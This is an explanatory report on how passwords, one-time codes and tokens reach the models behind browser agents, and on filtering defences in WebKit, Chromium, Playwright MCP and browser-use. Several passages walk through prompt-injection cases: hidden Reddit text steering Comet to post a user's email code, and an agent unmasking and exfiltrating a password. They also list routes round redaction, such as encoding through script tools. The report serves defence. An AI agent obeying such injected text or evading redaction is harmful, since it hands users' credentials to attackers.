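# Snapshot filtering against credential leakage in LLM browser agents, and why common frameworks do not turn it on by default

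## How a password reaches the model behind a browser agent

A browser agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read and operate web pages. The user writes a request, such as "download my latest electricity bill", and the agent opens the site, then clicks and types until it has the file. Some agents are browsers, like Perplexity's Comet, and others are browser extensions, like Anthropic's Claude in Chrome. Developers can also build their own agents with libraries such as the open-source Browser Use.

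Many of the tasks people want a browser agent to do require a login. In ordinary browsing, a password passes from the user's keyboard or password manager to the browser, and from there to the site. An agent adds a model to this path. The model needs a description of each page, called a snapshot, to choose the next step, and the snapshot can contain whatever is in the page's fields. Snapshot filtering means removing or replacing sensitive content in the snapshot before the model receives it. Some tools do this automatically, and others leave it to the developer.

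### The agent's loop

*Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) examines eight popular agents and describes a loop they all share. The software describes the current page to the model, receives an action, carries it out, and then either stops or starts again.

The software must read the page before it can describe it. It can read the DOM, the browser's internal tree of a page's elements, which scripts can also read, including any text typed into fields. It can read the accessibility tree, a simplified tree of roles, names and values that browsers build for screen readers. Or it can take a screenshot. Iqbal (2026) points out in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that agents borrowed all three from other consumers (scripts, assistive technology and people), and that these views were designed with little consideration for security and privacy.

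The software builds the snapshot from the DOM or the accessibility tree. The snapshot is usually a list of elements, each with a role such as "button", a name, a value if it has one, and a short identifier. The software sends it to the model with the user's request and the record of earlier steps. The model returns an action and the identifier of its target, such as a click on element e7. A model that works from screenshots returns coordinates instead. The software performs the action in the browser, then reads the changed page, often without a separate request. For example, most actions in Playwright MCP, a Microsoft tool that connects models to a browser, return a new snapshot, according to Playwright's *Snapshots*.

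A password typed at one step can appear in the page content at the next. Language models keep no memory between calls. Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *GapLeak* that the software therefore appends each observation to a working context, which serves as the agent's memory. Unless the software trims that context, it resends a password that appeared in one snapshot to the model at every later step, even after the agent has left the login page.

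Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTDAM*, put the loop in mathematical form, which helps to locate the filter. At step t the website is in a state s_t. The agent receives an observation o_t, which shows only part of that state, and the model chooses an action a_t. A transition function F then gives the next state:

s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t)

In this setup, the observation has three parts: the user's instruction, any data the user supplied with it, and a representation of the web page. A snapshot filter edits only the third part. It does not change the state of the page itself, s_t, so the password is still in the page and the site still receives it when the agent submits the form.

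### An example login page

Suppose a user, Dana Reyes, has opened the login page of a fictional billing service and typed in a username, a password and a one-time code from a phone. Dana then hands the tab to an agent with the request to finish signing in and download the latest invoice. The page also has a "Show password" button and a hidden field with a session token, a string by which the site recognises this visit. An unfiltered snapshot might look like this:

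```
ILLUSTRATION (invented page and values)
Page: https://billing.example/login
- heading "Sign in" [ref=e1]
- textbox "Username" [ref=e2]: dana.reyes
- textbox "Password" [type=password] [ref=e3]: Tern-Quay-58
- button "Show password" [ref=e4]
- textbox "One-time code" [ref=e5]: 417902
- hidden "session_token" [ref=e6]: 9f2c7be041
- button "Sign in" [ref=e7]
```

The snapshot's layout loosely follows Playwright's. Its contents show the worst case, in which the software copies every value it finds in the DOM.

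Dana's screen shows the password as a row of dots, but a script that reads the field gets plain text, as Scheuhammer (2016) remarked on a mailing list of the web's accessibility standards group. The accessibility tree may instead contain bullets, which are the expected accessible value of a password field in a test file (*password-field-value-expected.txt*) for WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari. Iqbal notes that the tree also omits hidden inputs, such as the one holding the token, although the browser submits them with the form. So even without a filter, whether lines e3 and e6 reveal anything depends on how the software reads the page.

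A screenshot of the same page would show a readable username and one-time code, the password as dots, and no token. If Dana or the agent clicks "Show password", the next screenshot will show the password too, because such buttons commonly work by turning the password field into an ordinary text field.

### Four routes of leakage

The page is only one way for a credential to get out.

The simplest route is the user's prompt. Dana could have written "log in as dana.reyes with the password Tern-Quay-58", and the model would have had the password before the browser opened any page. Vendors warn against this. Amazon's *Nova Act SDK*, the manual for a toolkit for building browser agents, tells developers to have the model click on the password field and then type the password with ordinary code, so that it never enters the prompt. A filter that works only on snapshots can't remove a password from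 the prompt, because the prompt is a different part of the observation.

The second route is the observation of the page, as text or as an image, and this is where snapshot filtering acts. Amazon's manual warns that if the agent acts while the screen displays sensitive information, the screenshots will contain that information, even if the model had no part in entering it. AWS's *Data protection in Amazon Nova Act* limits the warning to data that appears "unobstructed" in the browser. On the example page, dots would hide the password in a screenshot, but the code would be visible.

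Logs and recordings are the third route. Nova Act writes an HTML trace of each run to a file, and it can also record a video of the whole session and upload traces and screenshots to a storage bucket. The GitHub user fredluz reported in the issue *Sensitive values leaked into stdout and model transcripts* that Browse, a command-line browser for agents, repeated typed text in its output and that its command for listing forms printed the contents of filled password fields in plain text. That output goes back to the model and also ends up in chat logs, terminal history and traces.

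Printed output commonly reaches the model in other kinds of agents too. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied third-party add-ons for agents, called skills, and found 1,708 security issues in 520 of them. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities, because agent frameworks feed printed output into the model's context. Skills do many things besides browsing, so this percentage does not apply to browser agents, but their debug output reaches the model in the same way.

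Snapshot filtering covers only part of this third route. If a log stores the text that the model received, the filter has already cleaned that text. But a screen recording, a saved copy of the page's HTML or a message such as "Typed Tern-Quay-58" comes from elsewhere in the software and does not pass through the filter.

In the fourth route, the agent itself sends a credential to the wrong site. Iqbal recounts a test in which researchers asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, it filled in the saved address and card details without asking and completed the purchase. Agents can leak login credentials in the same way, and *CredLeakBench* (2026) records such leaks from every model it covers. Filtering the snapshot does not prevent this, because a model that has only a placeholder for the password can still ask the software to type the password into a look-alike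 page. The software will then send the real value unless it checks the destination.

### Who could obtain the secret

The company that runs the model is the first party to consider because it receives the snapshot. Ukani and colleagues note that the browser and the model can each run on the user's machine or on a remote server. Running the model locally removes this party. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that with a remote model, user data "leaves the user's control entirely".

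Once a password reaches the provider, the provider's policy determines what happens to it. For its ChatGPT agent, since withdrawn, OpenAI kept chats and screenshots until the user deleted them, then removed them from its systems within 90 days. A limited number of staff and contractors could view the content to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user had opted out, improve the models, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. A password caught in a screenshot therefore existed in a second place for months or longer, perhaps without its owner's knowledge, although none of this amounts to theft.

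Anyone who can read the logs could also see the password. When a company builds an agent for its own use, these readers are often its own staff. AWS stores Nova Act's usage metrics and logs in the customer's account, where the customer's permission settings determine who has access. An engineer investigating a failed run could open a trace and find a colleague's password. AWS also warns that data entered into its services may end up in diagnostic logs.

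An outside attacker has neither kind of access, so they must get the agent to hand over the secret. The usual method is prompt injection, which is text on a page or in a message that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. The agent then acts on it with the user's authority. This works because the user's request and the page reach the model as one stream of text. An advertisement and the site's own checkout button have different origins and powers in the browser, but Iqbal observes that both are just text in a snapshot.

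Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, demonstrated an attack on the Comet browser in August 2025. They hid instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment and asked the browser to summarise the page. The agent looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, opened the user's Gmail, read the code, and posted both the address and the code as a reply on Reddit, where an attacker could use them to take over the Perplexity account.

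The code in that attack appeared as ordinary page text in the body of an email, so a filter that looks for password fields would have let it through. Hiding a value from the snapshot also doesn't stop an agent from fetching it. In a demonstration in *Mind the Web* (2025), injected text led an agent to unmask a password that the browser had filled in and send it to an outside server. The problem continued after the first round of fixes. In June 2026 the security firm LayerX got all six AI browser tools it tested to leak data by presenting the interaction as a game (Horne, 2026, *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*).

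A filter still helps against an attacker who injects text, because injected text cannot extract a password that was never in the model's context. The filter offers no protection beyond that, and its protection weakens with each other way the agent can read the page.

### Four ways to keep the secret from the model

Field masking hides a field's value based on the field's type, such as a password input, without needing to know the value in advance. On the example page, the software would find the type "password" on line e3 and remove Tern-Quay-58 or replace it with dots.

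In secret substitution, the developer lists secrets in advance, and the software replaces them with placeholders wherever they appear as text. The model reads and writes a placeholder such as x_password, and the software substitutes the real value when it types into the page.

Screenshot masking paints over sensitive regions of a page's screenshot before the model receives it. *PrivWeb* (2025) describes a variant in which the software deletes the sensitive element and re-renders the page before taking the screenshot.

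With login outside the model, a password manager, the browser or the user enters the credential, so the model never handles it. In 1Password's service for Anthropic's Claude, for example, the agent requests access, the user approves, and the password manager fills in the page directly.

Field masking and secret substitution are the two main forms of snapshot filtering, and they fail on different lines of the example. Field masking needs no preparation and works for passwords the developer does not know. But it misses the one-time code if the site built that field as a plain text box, and it misses the password after a click on "Show password" if the filter checks only the field's current type. If Tern-Quay-58 is on the list of secrets, secret substitution still catches it after the click and would also catch it in an error message. Nobody can list 417902 or the session token beforehand, because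 they do not exist until shortly before the login.

Signing in outside the model avoids both difficulties for the password, and also for the code if the user or the password manager supplies it. However, the browser stays logged in. In ChatGPT's current cloud browser, the user enters credentials in a secure form that the model cannot read, and the login persists for future tasks until it expires, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. An attacker who injects instructions into such a session has no password to steal, but may be able to reach Dana's invoices without one.

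## Accessibility trees: browsers that mask passwords for screen readers

Browser makers began masking passwords before browser agents existed, to protect people who use screen readers. These programs read pages aloud to blind users and take their text from the accessibility tree, so an unmasked password in that tree could be spoken aloud. Agents that build their snapshots from the same tree inherit this masking and its gaps.

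### Bullets instead of passwords

A browser can protect a password by supplying no value at all. Mozilla's *Accessibility/XForms:PasswordField*, a design for an older type of web form, takes this approach, so the value of a password field "cannot be obtained".

WebKit instead supplies the dots that a sighted user sees. The Mac version has done so since January 2014, when Fleizach (2014), in *AX: Mac: Expose the visible text of a password field to AX*, made the displayed text available to VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader. ("AX" is WebKit's abbreviation for accessibility.)

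WebKit's developers check this behaviour with small test pages. In one, a password field contains "test", and the expected accessible value is four bullets. An iOS test sets the field to "Hello World" and checks that WebKit returns a different string of the same length. In another, the script inserts "foo" into a password field, and WebKit should then show three bullets. So the mask hides the password from software that reads the accessibility tree, but the software can still type into the field. An agent with such a tree can check that the field is filled without learning the password.

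### Hidden text in ordinary fields

WebKit at first used a field's type to decide whether to mask it. That rule missed other fields once the browser could hide their contents too. In November 2021, *Add support for marking an input as being autofilled with obscured content* (Rousso, 2021) gave WebKit a way to fill in a field and hide its text on the screen, whether or not it was a password input.

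A sighted user could not read that text, but assistive software could. Wilcock (2023), in *WebKit AX APIs expose secure text that is visibly hidden through HTMLInputElement::isAutoFilledAndObscured*, reported the problem in March 2023 and fixed it within three days. The fix replaced the old check, isPasswordField, with a broader one:

isSecureField = isPasswordField OR isAutoFilledAndObscured

Both conditions depend on how the site or browser marked the field rather than on its contents, so the one-time code Dana typed in by hand would stay readable in the tree.

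WebKit's developers have since added a stronger option for autofilled fields. In *Add the ability to redact or replace the contents of AutoFilled text fields*, Hsieh (2025) recorded it in November as part of a set of debugging features.

### CVE-2023-32359: a password in another element's name

Even when WebKit masked a password field's value, the password could appear elsewhere in the accessibility tree (CVE-2023-32359).

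It involved aria-labelledby, an HTML attribute that tells the browser to take one element's accessible name from another element. Sites normally point it at a visible caption. If a site pointed it at a password field, WebKit used the contents of the field as the name:

```
ILLUSTRATION (invented page and values)
<input id="pw" type="password" aria-label="Password" value="Tern-Quay-58">
<button aria-labelledby="pw">Sign in</button>

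Tree before the fix:
- textbox "Password": ••••••••••••
- button "Tern-Quay-58"

Tree after the fix:
- textbox "Password": ••••••••••••
- button "••••••••••••"
```

McHugh (2022) reported the bug in December 2022 in *AX: Don't include password input value in aria-labelledby description*. The test pages for the fix cover a button that takes its name directly from a password field and one that takes it from text with a password field in the middle. In the second case, the password would have appeared inside an otherwise harmless sentence.

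The cause was a function called accessibleNameForNode. McHugh (2023) explained in the commit message that it returned the raw contents of the password field. It computed the name from the real value rather than the masked one the tree displayed for the field itself.

McHugh's first patch returned an empty string instead. A reviewer, Andres Gonzalez, objected that VoiceOver users should be able to move through the characters with the arrow keys and know how many there are, as sighted users can. The final version, which WebKit adopted on 31 March 2023, therefore returns one bullet per character.

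Apple (2023) announced the fix for iPhones and iPads on 25 October 2023 in its security notes for iOS 16.7.2, which warned that VoiceOver might read a user's password aloud. Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-32359* (2023) lists the flaw's severity as 7.5 out of 10, or "High".

The same mistake is easy to make in a snapshot filter, because the software may compute other attributes from the value that the filter masks. A filter that blanks the value on line e3 of the example snapshot would leave a button named Tern-Quay-58 unchanged.

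A developer can prevent this by masking the value where every other computation reads it, or by adding a check to each computation. McHugh's fix added checks, which works only if nobody forgets a computation and every check uses the same rule. According to the commit message, the fix used isPasswordField, although Wilcock had introduced the broader isSecureField three weeks earlier. If so, the fix would not have covered an autofilled, obscured text box that served as another element's label.

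A filter can also search the finished snapshot for the password field's current value. This would find copies in names and descriptions wherever they came from, but a very short password might also match unrelated text.

### Chromium's password fields

The accessibility tree in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, matters because many agent tools control Chrome. In Chromium's code from November 2014, the rendering engine, Blink, returned an empty string for a password field's text and value, and −1 for its length, so assistive software had nothing to read there.

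The change that contains this code, *Add an accessibility setting to expose password values* (dmazzoni, 2014), also added a setting that makes Blink expose the plain text, so the mask depended on that setting as well as on the field's type. The setting was added to support Android's screen reader, which spoke passwords as the user typed them if headphones were plugged in and otherwise said "dot dot dot".

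By April 2015, Chromium had switched to exposing bullets instead of password values in its accessibility tree. dmazzoni (2015), in *Improve accessibility test for input type=password*, extended a test to check that bullets replace the value and that the tree exposes the cursor position correctly, and updated the expected results for Windows, Mac and Android. This evidence is more than eleven years old, so a current release of Chrome may return something different.

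### What the bullets reveal

Showing one bullet per character reveals the length of the password. WebKit's developers once tried to hide the length from malicious assistive software by always returning an invalid range when software requested the selected text range in a secure field. Wilcock (2024) removed this restriction in December 2024 in *AX: Getting the selected text range for secure fields ...*. Software could already learn the length in several other ways, and the restriction broke text editing for some legitimate assistive tools.

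Chromium had dropped the same restriction in March 2015. Its change description gives a different origin for the rule, an attempt to imitate other Mac text fields, and does not mention an attacker.

For a long random password, the length is worth little. Suppose a site accepts 94 different characters and an attacker plans to try every password of up to 12 characters. The number of candidates is

94 + 94² + ... + 94¹² ≈ (94/93) × 94¹²

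About 98.9% of possible passwords of up to 12 characters, drawn from a set of 94, have exactly 12 characters. An attacker who sees 12 bullets can skip the shorter ones, which saves about 1% of the work. The length is more useful when the password is short or a person made it up. With six bullets, there are at most 94⁶, or about 690 billion, possibilities. For a password a person made up, an attacker with a list of common passwords can discard every entry of the wrong length.

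The bullets also show that the field is filled. If the browser returned an empty string instead, a model could not tell a masked password from a missing one and might try to enter it again. A fixed-length mask would show that the field is filled without revealing the password's length, but VoiceOver users would lose the character count that Gonzalez wanted them to have.

### The browser's tree or the tool's own

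The browser's password masking applies to an agent tool's snapshot only if the tool reads the browser's accessibility tree. A tool that instead runs a script in the page to build its own tree from the DOM has access to the unmasked value.

Puppeteer, a Google library for controlling browsers from code, captures the current state of the browser's accessibility tree and by default discards nodes that most screen readers do not use (*Accessibility.snapshot() method*). The results vary with the browser. In tests from Puppeteer (2018), a text field has the role "textbox" in Chrome and "entry" in Firefox, and some fields that have a name in Chrome have none in Firefox. Any masking would also vary, because it too comes from the browser.

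Chrome DevTools MCP, which builds on Puppeteer, connects models to Chrome through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to tools. Glama's *take snapshot* reproduces the snapshot code from a fork, or modified copy, of the project. The code calls Puppeteer's snapshot function, includes any embedded pages, and numbers the elements so that the model can refer to them. The field values therefore come from Chrome's accessibility tree. If Chrome still masks passwords as Chromium did in 2015, the model will receive bullets instead of the password from an ordinary password field, even without a filter in Chrome DevTools MCP.

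This would protect the password only in the snapshot. The project's README for version 1.1.1, *Chrome DevTools for agents*, warns that connected programs can inspect and modify any data in the browser, and advises users not to expose sensitive information they do not want to share. An agent with this access can read a password field in other ways.

Typing can also expose passwords to the model. The tool's "fill" command takes the text to enter as a parameter, according to the reference that Glama reproduces, so a model that uses it to log in must already have the password. According to the same reference, commands such as "fill" and "drag" return no new snapshot unless the model asks for one, so page content enters the model's context less often than with Playwright MCP.

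Playwright, the library beneath Playwright MCP, has used both methods. Its *Accessibility* documentation for version 1.6.0 describes a function that gives access to Blink's own tree. The code for a later function, ariaSnapshot, in Playwright's *chore: implement locator.ariaSnapshot* instead runs a script inside the page to compute the snapshot.

A tool that computes its own tree can describe a page the same way in every browser, which is useful because accessibility is "a very platform-specific thing", according to the 1.6.0 documentation. But its developers have to write the masking themselves, because WebKit's bullets, its rule for autofilled fields and its fix for aria-labelledby do not apply to a script that reads the DOM directly. In one of Playwright's tests, an ordinary input with the value "hello world" produces the line "textbox: hello world". A password input would produce the same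 kind of line unless Playwright's script made an exception for it.

People have worried before that a password hidden on the screen can be read in the DOM. The message *HTML 5.1 input type="password" is not sufficiently secure in browsers*, posted to a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) mailing list in June 2016, described how someone could use another person's computer, let the browser fill in a password and read it in the browser's inspection tool. The writer called this a security hole and wanted the HTML standard to forbid it.

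Scripts can also get different text from the same page, depending on how they read it. Mozilla's *Consider supporting -webkit-text-security for webcompat* includes an engineer's tests of a style setting that makes a browser draw ordinary text as solid shapes. When a script read a selection of this text in Safari or Chrome, it received the shapes. The page's textContent property, which scripts can also read, contained the original words. The engineer found "no useful logic" in which functions masked the text, so a developer who sees masked text from one function cannot assume that another will mask it.

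## Playwright MCP: full snapshots, with optional removal of listed secrets

Playwright MCP sends the model a description of the whole page after most actions. It can remove secrets from that description, but only those the developer has listed in advance. As of November 2026, the complete list of options in Playwright's *Configuration* includes none that masks fields by type, so a developer who wants to hide every password field has to write separate code to do so.

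### What the server returns by default

The model controls the browser through tools, which are named commands such as browser_click and browser_type. Playwright offers more than 70. A setting determines whether their responses include a snapshot, with "full" as the default and "none" as the only alternative. The default has changed within a year. NewReleases' *github microsoft/playwright-mcp v0.0.51*, a copy of Microsoft's release notes from December 2025, lists the default as "incremental".

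In "none" mode, the model has to request page content. It can request a snapshot of the whole page or of one element, or search the snapshot with browser_find, which returns the matching lines and a little context. Playwright recommends searching on large pages because it uses fewer tokens than a full snapshot. Searching also sends less of the page to the model, but a search for "Password" would return the line with the password field.

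The server also allows image responses by default, and browser_take_screenshot is a core tool that is always on. A developer can set image responses to "omit".

Typed text also comes back in generated code. Each response includes the Playwright code for the action so that a tester can save it. In an example in Playwright's *Testing & Assertions*, the model types "Buy groceries" and the response includes those words in a line of code. A password that the model types in plain text would come back the same way unless the developer turns code generation off.

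In Microsoft's own examples, agents type passwords in plain text. The login example in Playwright's *Interaction*, which documents the command-line version, has the agent fill the password field with "s3cureP@ss!". No snapshot filter could have kept that password from the model.

### Password fields in the 2024 code

In 2024, Playwright added the values of form fields to its snapshots with these two lines:

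```
if (element instanceof HTMLInputElement || element instanceof HTMLTextAreaElement)
  result.children = [element.value];
```

The condition is true for every input and every multi-line text box, including password fields, because the code does not check the input's type. The second line copies the field's current value, which for a password field is the password in plain text. On the example login page, line e3 would therefore contain Tern-Quay-58.

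The 2024 code had no exemption for passwords, and none of the tests that came with the change contains a password field. The current release may have an exemption, since Playwright's *Snapshot testing*, as of December 2026, describes inputs "of type text" as showing their values and does not mention password inputs. Developers can check their own version by typing an invented password into a login page and requesting a snapshot.

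### Why a testing tool includes field values

Playwright is a library for testing websites, and testers need to know what is in a form. In a snapshot test, the tester writes down all or part of the expected accessibility tree, and the test fails if the page doesn't match it.

One example in the documentation is an email field that contains "not-an-email" and that the page has marked as invalid. The expected line is:

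```
- textbox "Email" [invalid]: not-an-email
```

The value at the end lets the tester confirm that the field still contains the text the page rejected. Playwright calls these expected trees "templates", as in the title of the 2024 change, "treat input value as text in templates".

Playwright can also write the template itself. One test in the 2024 change supplies an empty template for a page whose only field contains "hello world" and checks that Playwright produces a patch adding the line "textbox: hello world" to the test's source code. With the code from that change, a tester who did the same on Dana's filled-in login page would get a patch containing Dana's password. If the tester applied the patch and shared the test, everyone with access to the source code could read the password.

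Playwright MCP lets a model do this kind of testing if the developer turns on the testing tools. The model can then check a field with browser_verify_value or look for text with browser_verify_text_visible. The second tool takes the text "as printed in the snapshot", so it could fail if the snapshot showed bullets where the page showed the text. Each successful check adds a line to the generated test.

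Masking only password fields would affect few such tests. A template can omit a field's value and still match, and in most form tests the model typed the password itself. The credentials are also often invented, so letting the model see them does no harm. For example, one documented test enters "password123" and "password456" to check that the page displays "Passwords do not match".

### How the secrets option works

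The secrets option is a form of secret substitution. For Dana's login, it would work like this:

1. The developer writes a text file with a name and a value on each line, such as x_password=Tern-Quay-58, and starts the server with the option --secrets and the path to the file.
2. The developer mentions the name x_password in the prompt, so that the model can use it as a placeholder.
3. The model calls browser_type with e3 as the target and x_password as the text.
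4. The server looks up x_password in the file and types Tern-Quay-58 into the page. In the code that it returns to the model, it writes SECRET_x_password, according to Playwright's *Forms*.
5. The server searches its response for the listed values and redacts any that it finds before the model receives the response.

The last step does not depend on the others. If Dana had typed the password by hand, the server would still find it in the snapshot, because it searches for the value wherever it came from.

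A secret's name should be unusual because the server identifies the secret by that name when the model types it. If the developer named a secret "password" and the model typed that word into a site's search box, the server would presumably enter the real password.

Playwright MCP's documentation does not mention any check on which site receives the value, so a look-alike login page could receive the real password. Browser Use, by contrast, can restrict a secret to particular domains, according to its *sensitive data* documentation. Playwright MCP does have separate lists of allowed and blocked sites, but they do not cover redirects.

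Microsoft describes the secrets option as "a convenience, not a security boundary." It prevents accidental leaks, such as when a page displays a password the user has just entered, but Microsoft does not promise that it will stop someone who is trying to extract the secret. Microsoft uses almost the same words for the lists of sites, which people can deliberately work around, and tells developers to rely on permissions in the client, the program that connects the model to the server.

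### What exact matching catches and misses

The server redacts "matching plain text". The example below assumes that it replaces every occurrence of a listed value, including occurrences inside longer strings.

Suppose the billing service also uses a PIN, which Dana has set to 2026. The developer lists the password and the PIN, but does not know about a second password, for an archive, which comes from the browser's saved logins. The site also puts the main password into a link in Base64, a common encoding that anyone can reverse without a key.

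```
ILLUSTRATION (invented page, values and style of redaction)
Secrets file:
x_password=Tern-Quay-58
x_pin=2026

Before redaction:
- textbox "Password" [ref=e3]: Tern-Quay-58
- textbox "PIN" [ref=e4]: 2026
- textbox "Archive password" [ref=e5]: Wren-Loft-31
- link "Invoice 120268, due 3 May 2026" [ref=e8]
- link "Stay signed in" [ref=e9]:
  - /url: /auth?k=VGVybi1RdWF5LTU4
- text: © 2026 Billing Example

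After redaction:
- textbox "Password" [ref=e3]: {x_password}
- textbox "PIN" [ref=e4]: {x_pin}
- textbox "Archive password" [ref=e5]: Wren-Loft-31
- link "Invoice 1{x_pin}8, due 3 May {x_pin}" [ref=e8]
- link "Stay signed in" [ref=e9]:
  - /url: /auth?k=VGVybi1RdWF5LTU4
- text: © {x_pin} Billing Example
```

The server makes five replacements, but only two hide a secret. The other three replace ordinary text, so the model can no longer read the invoice number or the year the payment is due. They also reveal the PIN, because a copyright notice normally contains a year, and a model that reads "© {x_pin}" can guess which one.

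Two secrets get through. One is the archive password, which nobody listed, though field masking would have caught it if the site had built the field as a password input. The other is the encoded password, VGVybi1RdWF5LTU4, which does not contain the string it encodes, Tern-Quay-58.

Dana's PIN is an unlucky choice, but a random PIN can collide with page text too. Take a page that lists 25 invoices, each with a 12-digit number. A 12-digit number contains nine overlapping four-digit sequences, so the page has at most 25 × 9 = 225 different ones. There are 10,000 possible PINs, so the chance that a random one appears somewhere in the list is at most

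225 / 10,000 = 2.25%

An agent that reads dozens of such pages will probably encounter a false match. A random 12-character password drawn from 94 characters has 94¹², or about 4.8 × 10²³, possible values, so an accidental match will practically never happen. The option therefore works much better for long passwords than for PINs.

Encoding can also occur on well-built sites. When a browser submits an ordinary web form, it writes certain characters as codes, so the password from Microsoft's login example, s3cureP@ss!, becomes s3cureP%40ss%21. A model that retrieves the details of the login request could receive this version, and a search for the original would not find it. Line breaks can cause the same problem. Playwright's snapshots put a paragraph of several lines on one line, so a private key that the developer listed with its line breaks might no longer match.

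A developer could also add the encoded forms to the file as secrets. This would help with encodings the developer expects, but no list could cover every encoding.

### From the 2025 request to the 2026 fix

At first, the option did not cover the browser's console, a log where a page's scripts write messages, usually for debugging. If the billing site's script logged the contents of the login form, the password would appear in the console in plain text.

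Bug0's *Playwright MCP and CLI now redact secrets from console logs* traces the demand for wider coverage to August 2025, when a user filed an issue asking for a setup where "real credentials never touch the model, only placeholders are visible to the LLM." Bug0 sells automated testing and uses the article to advertise its own placeholder system, so it has a reason to emphasize gaps in Microsoft's. But the release notes confirm the fix. NewReleases' *github microsoft/playwright-mcp v0.0.77* lists "Redact secrets in console log artifacts", and NewReleases' *github microsoft/playwright-cli v0.1.15*, dated 30 June 2026, lists the same change for the command-line version. According to Bug0, the two releases came a day apart.

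The sources differ slightly on what leaked. Bug0 describes text that the `browser_console_messages` tool returned directly to the model. The release notes refer to "captured console log artifacts", which suggests saved files. A saved log can still reach the model if the agent can open files, as coding agents usually can.

Microsoft listed the change to Playwright MCP among the bug fixes, and Bug0 found no security advisory or CVE number for it. That is consistent with calling the option a convenience, since a gap in redaction would be a vulnerability if redaction were a security boundary.

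Since the same release, the server also leaves the contents of data URLs out of every snapshot. Data URLs are files, such as images, written out as text inside a link. According to the command-line version's notes, large ones flooded the output. So Playwright MCP already removes some page content for every user, without a setting, to save space.

### Routes that remain open

The model can read the page with tools other than the snapshot. One core tool, browser_evaluate, runs JavaScript in the page, so it can read any field, including one that a snapshot filter has masked. If the script returns a listed password in plain text, the server should redact it. But if the script returns the password in Base64 or backwards, the server's search for the original text won't find it. An attacker could use injected text to ask for such a script. Another core tool, browser_run_code_unsafe, runs whole snippets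 of Playwright code.

The redaction also doesn't cover screenshots, because it searches only text. A password revealed with "Show password" would be legible in the image.

The testing tools give a model a slower way to find a password that it cannot see. browser_verify_value returns "Done" if a field contains the value the model supplies and an error if it does not, so the model could use it to test guesses. This would be quick for a four-digit PIN but hopeless for a long random password.

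Playwright MCP also keeps cookies and login state between sessions by default, and it saves the browser profile to disk unless the developer chooses the "isolated" setting. When the storage tools are on, the model can read cookies directly. A session cookie, like the session token on Dana's page, cannot be on the developer's list of secrets. The storage tools are off by default in the MCP server, but the command-line version enables every group of tools, according to Playwright's *Configuration* for that version.

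Files on disk are a further risk:

- **Saved session state.** One tool writes cookies and the site's local storage to a file. Bug0 notes that this is plain JSON, which anyone with access to the file can read.
- **Traces and HAR files.** A trace is a recording of a run for later debugging, and a HAR file is an archive of network traffic. Both can contain full requests and responses, including the headers that prove who is logged in. Currents, another company in the testing business, warns that test pipelines pass such files on to dashboards and log collectors, often without anyone noticing.
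- **Snapshots.** The command-line version saves each snapshot to a file and gives the agent a link to it, according to Playwright. A password that the redaction missed would remain in that file after the agent had finished.

These files may go into a folder such as .playwright-mcp/ by default, according to Playwright's *traces and screenshots*. Bug0 advises developers to assume every trace and HAR file contains secrets, limit who can download them, and remove any secrets before attaching the files to a public bug report.

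Bug0 reports that before version 0.0.40, a malicious website could also send commands to a Playwright MCP server running on a visitor's own computer (CVE-2025-9611). The attacker would not have needed to trick the model, because the server would have run the commands directly in a browser that might already be logged in. Microsoft fixed the flaw by making the server check which host each request is addressed to.

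## browser-use: placeholders for secrets the developer supplies

browser-use, a Python library from the company Browser Use, offers secret substitution through a parameter called sensitive_data. The developer passes in a dictionary that maps placeholders to real values. Unlike Playwright MCP's secrets file, the dictionary can also group the values by the sites that may receive them.

The details depend on the version, because 1.0 works quite differently from the 0.x releases. Zunic (2026), in *browser-use 1.0.8*, dates the first 0.x release to November 2024 and version 1.0 to 10 November 2026.

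### One login, message by message

Suppose a developer wants a 0.x agent to download Dana's latest invoice, and the login form is still empty:

```
ILLUSTRATION (invented page and values)
sensitive_data = {
  'https://billing.example': {
    'x_username': 'dana.reyes',
    'x_password': 'Tern-Quay-58',
  },
}
task = 'Log in to https://billing.example/login as x_username
        with password x_password and download the latest invoice'
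```

The task contains only the names of the secrets. To fill in a field, the model writes a name between tags, such as `<secret>x_password</secret>`, and the library replaces the tag with the real value before typing. Browser Use's 0.x tests show that the library also replaces real values with these tags before sending text to the model.

If the snapshot includes each field's current value, the login goes like this:

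| Step | On the page afterwards | In the next message to the model |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the page | Three empty fields | Three empty fields, and the task with its two placeholders |
| The agent enters the username | dana.reyes | `<secret>x_username</secret>` |
| The agent enters the password | Tern-Quay-58 | `<secret>x_password</secret>` |
| Dana enters the one-time code | 417902 | 417902 |
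| The agent clicks "Sign in" | Welcome, dana.reyes | Welcome, `<secret>x_username</secret>` |

The model gets through the login without either listed value. It does receive the one-time code, which the developer could not list in advance.

The replacement also hides some failures. According to an older, fuller version of Browser Use's documentation, if the model uses a name that isn't in the dictionary, the library logs a warning and leaves the tag unchanged. A misspelled name can then leave the literal text `<secret>x_pasword</secret>` in the password field. To the model, this looks almost the same as a successful entry, and the first clear sign of trouble may be the site's error message.

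The model also cannot adapt a value it cannot read. The same documentation gives the example of a date of birth, 1990-12-31, which the model could not enter by clicking through a calendar. It could not split a value across several fields either, as some sites require for a code with one box per digit. In these cases, the developer has to write a custom function that fills in the page.

### Limits on where a secret can go

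In the simplest form of the dictionary, every secret is available on every site, so a look-alike billing page could receive Dana's password. If the developer groups the secrets by site, the library checks the page's address before typing a secret. The library ignores this grouping when it filters text. In the tests, it removes every listed value from a message, whichever site the value belongs to.

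The pattern `example.com` matches only the https version of that exact host, and a developer who wants subdomains has to write `*.example.com`. The library rejects the pattern `example.*` because, as the documentation points out, `google.*` would also match google.ninja. In one test, the library correctly rejects the address `https://example.com@evil.com`, which looks like example.com but leads to evil.com.

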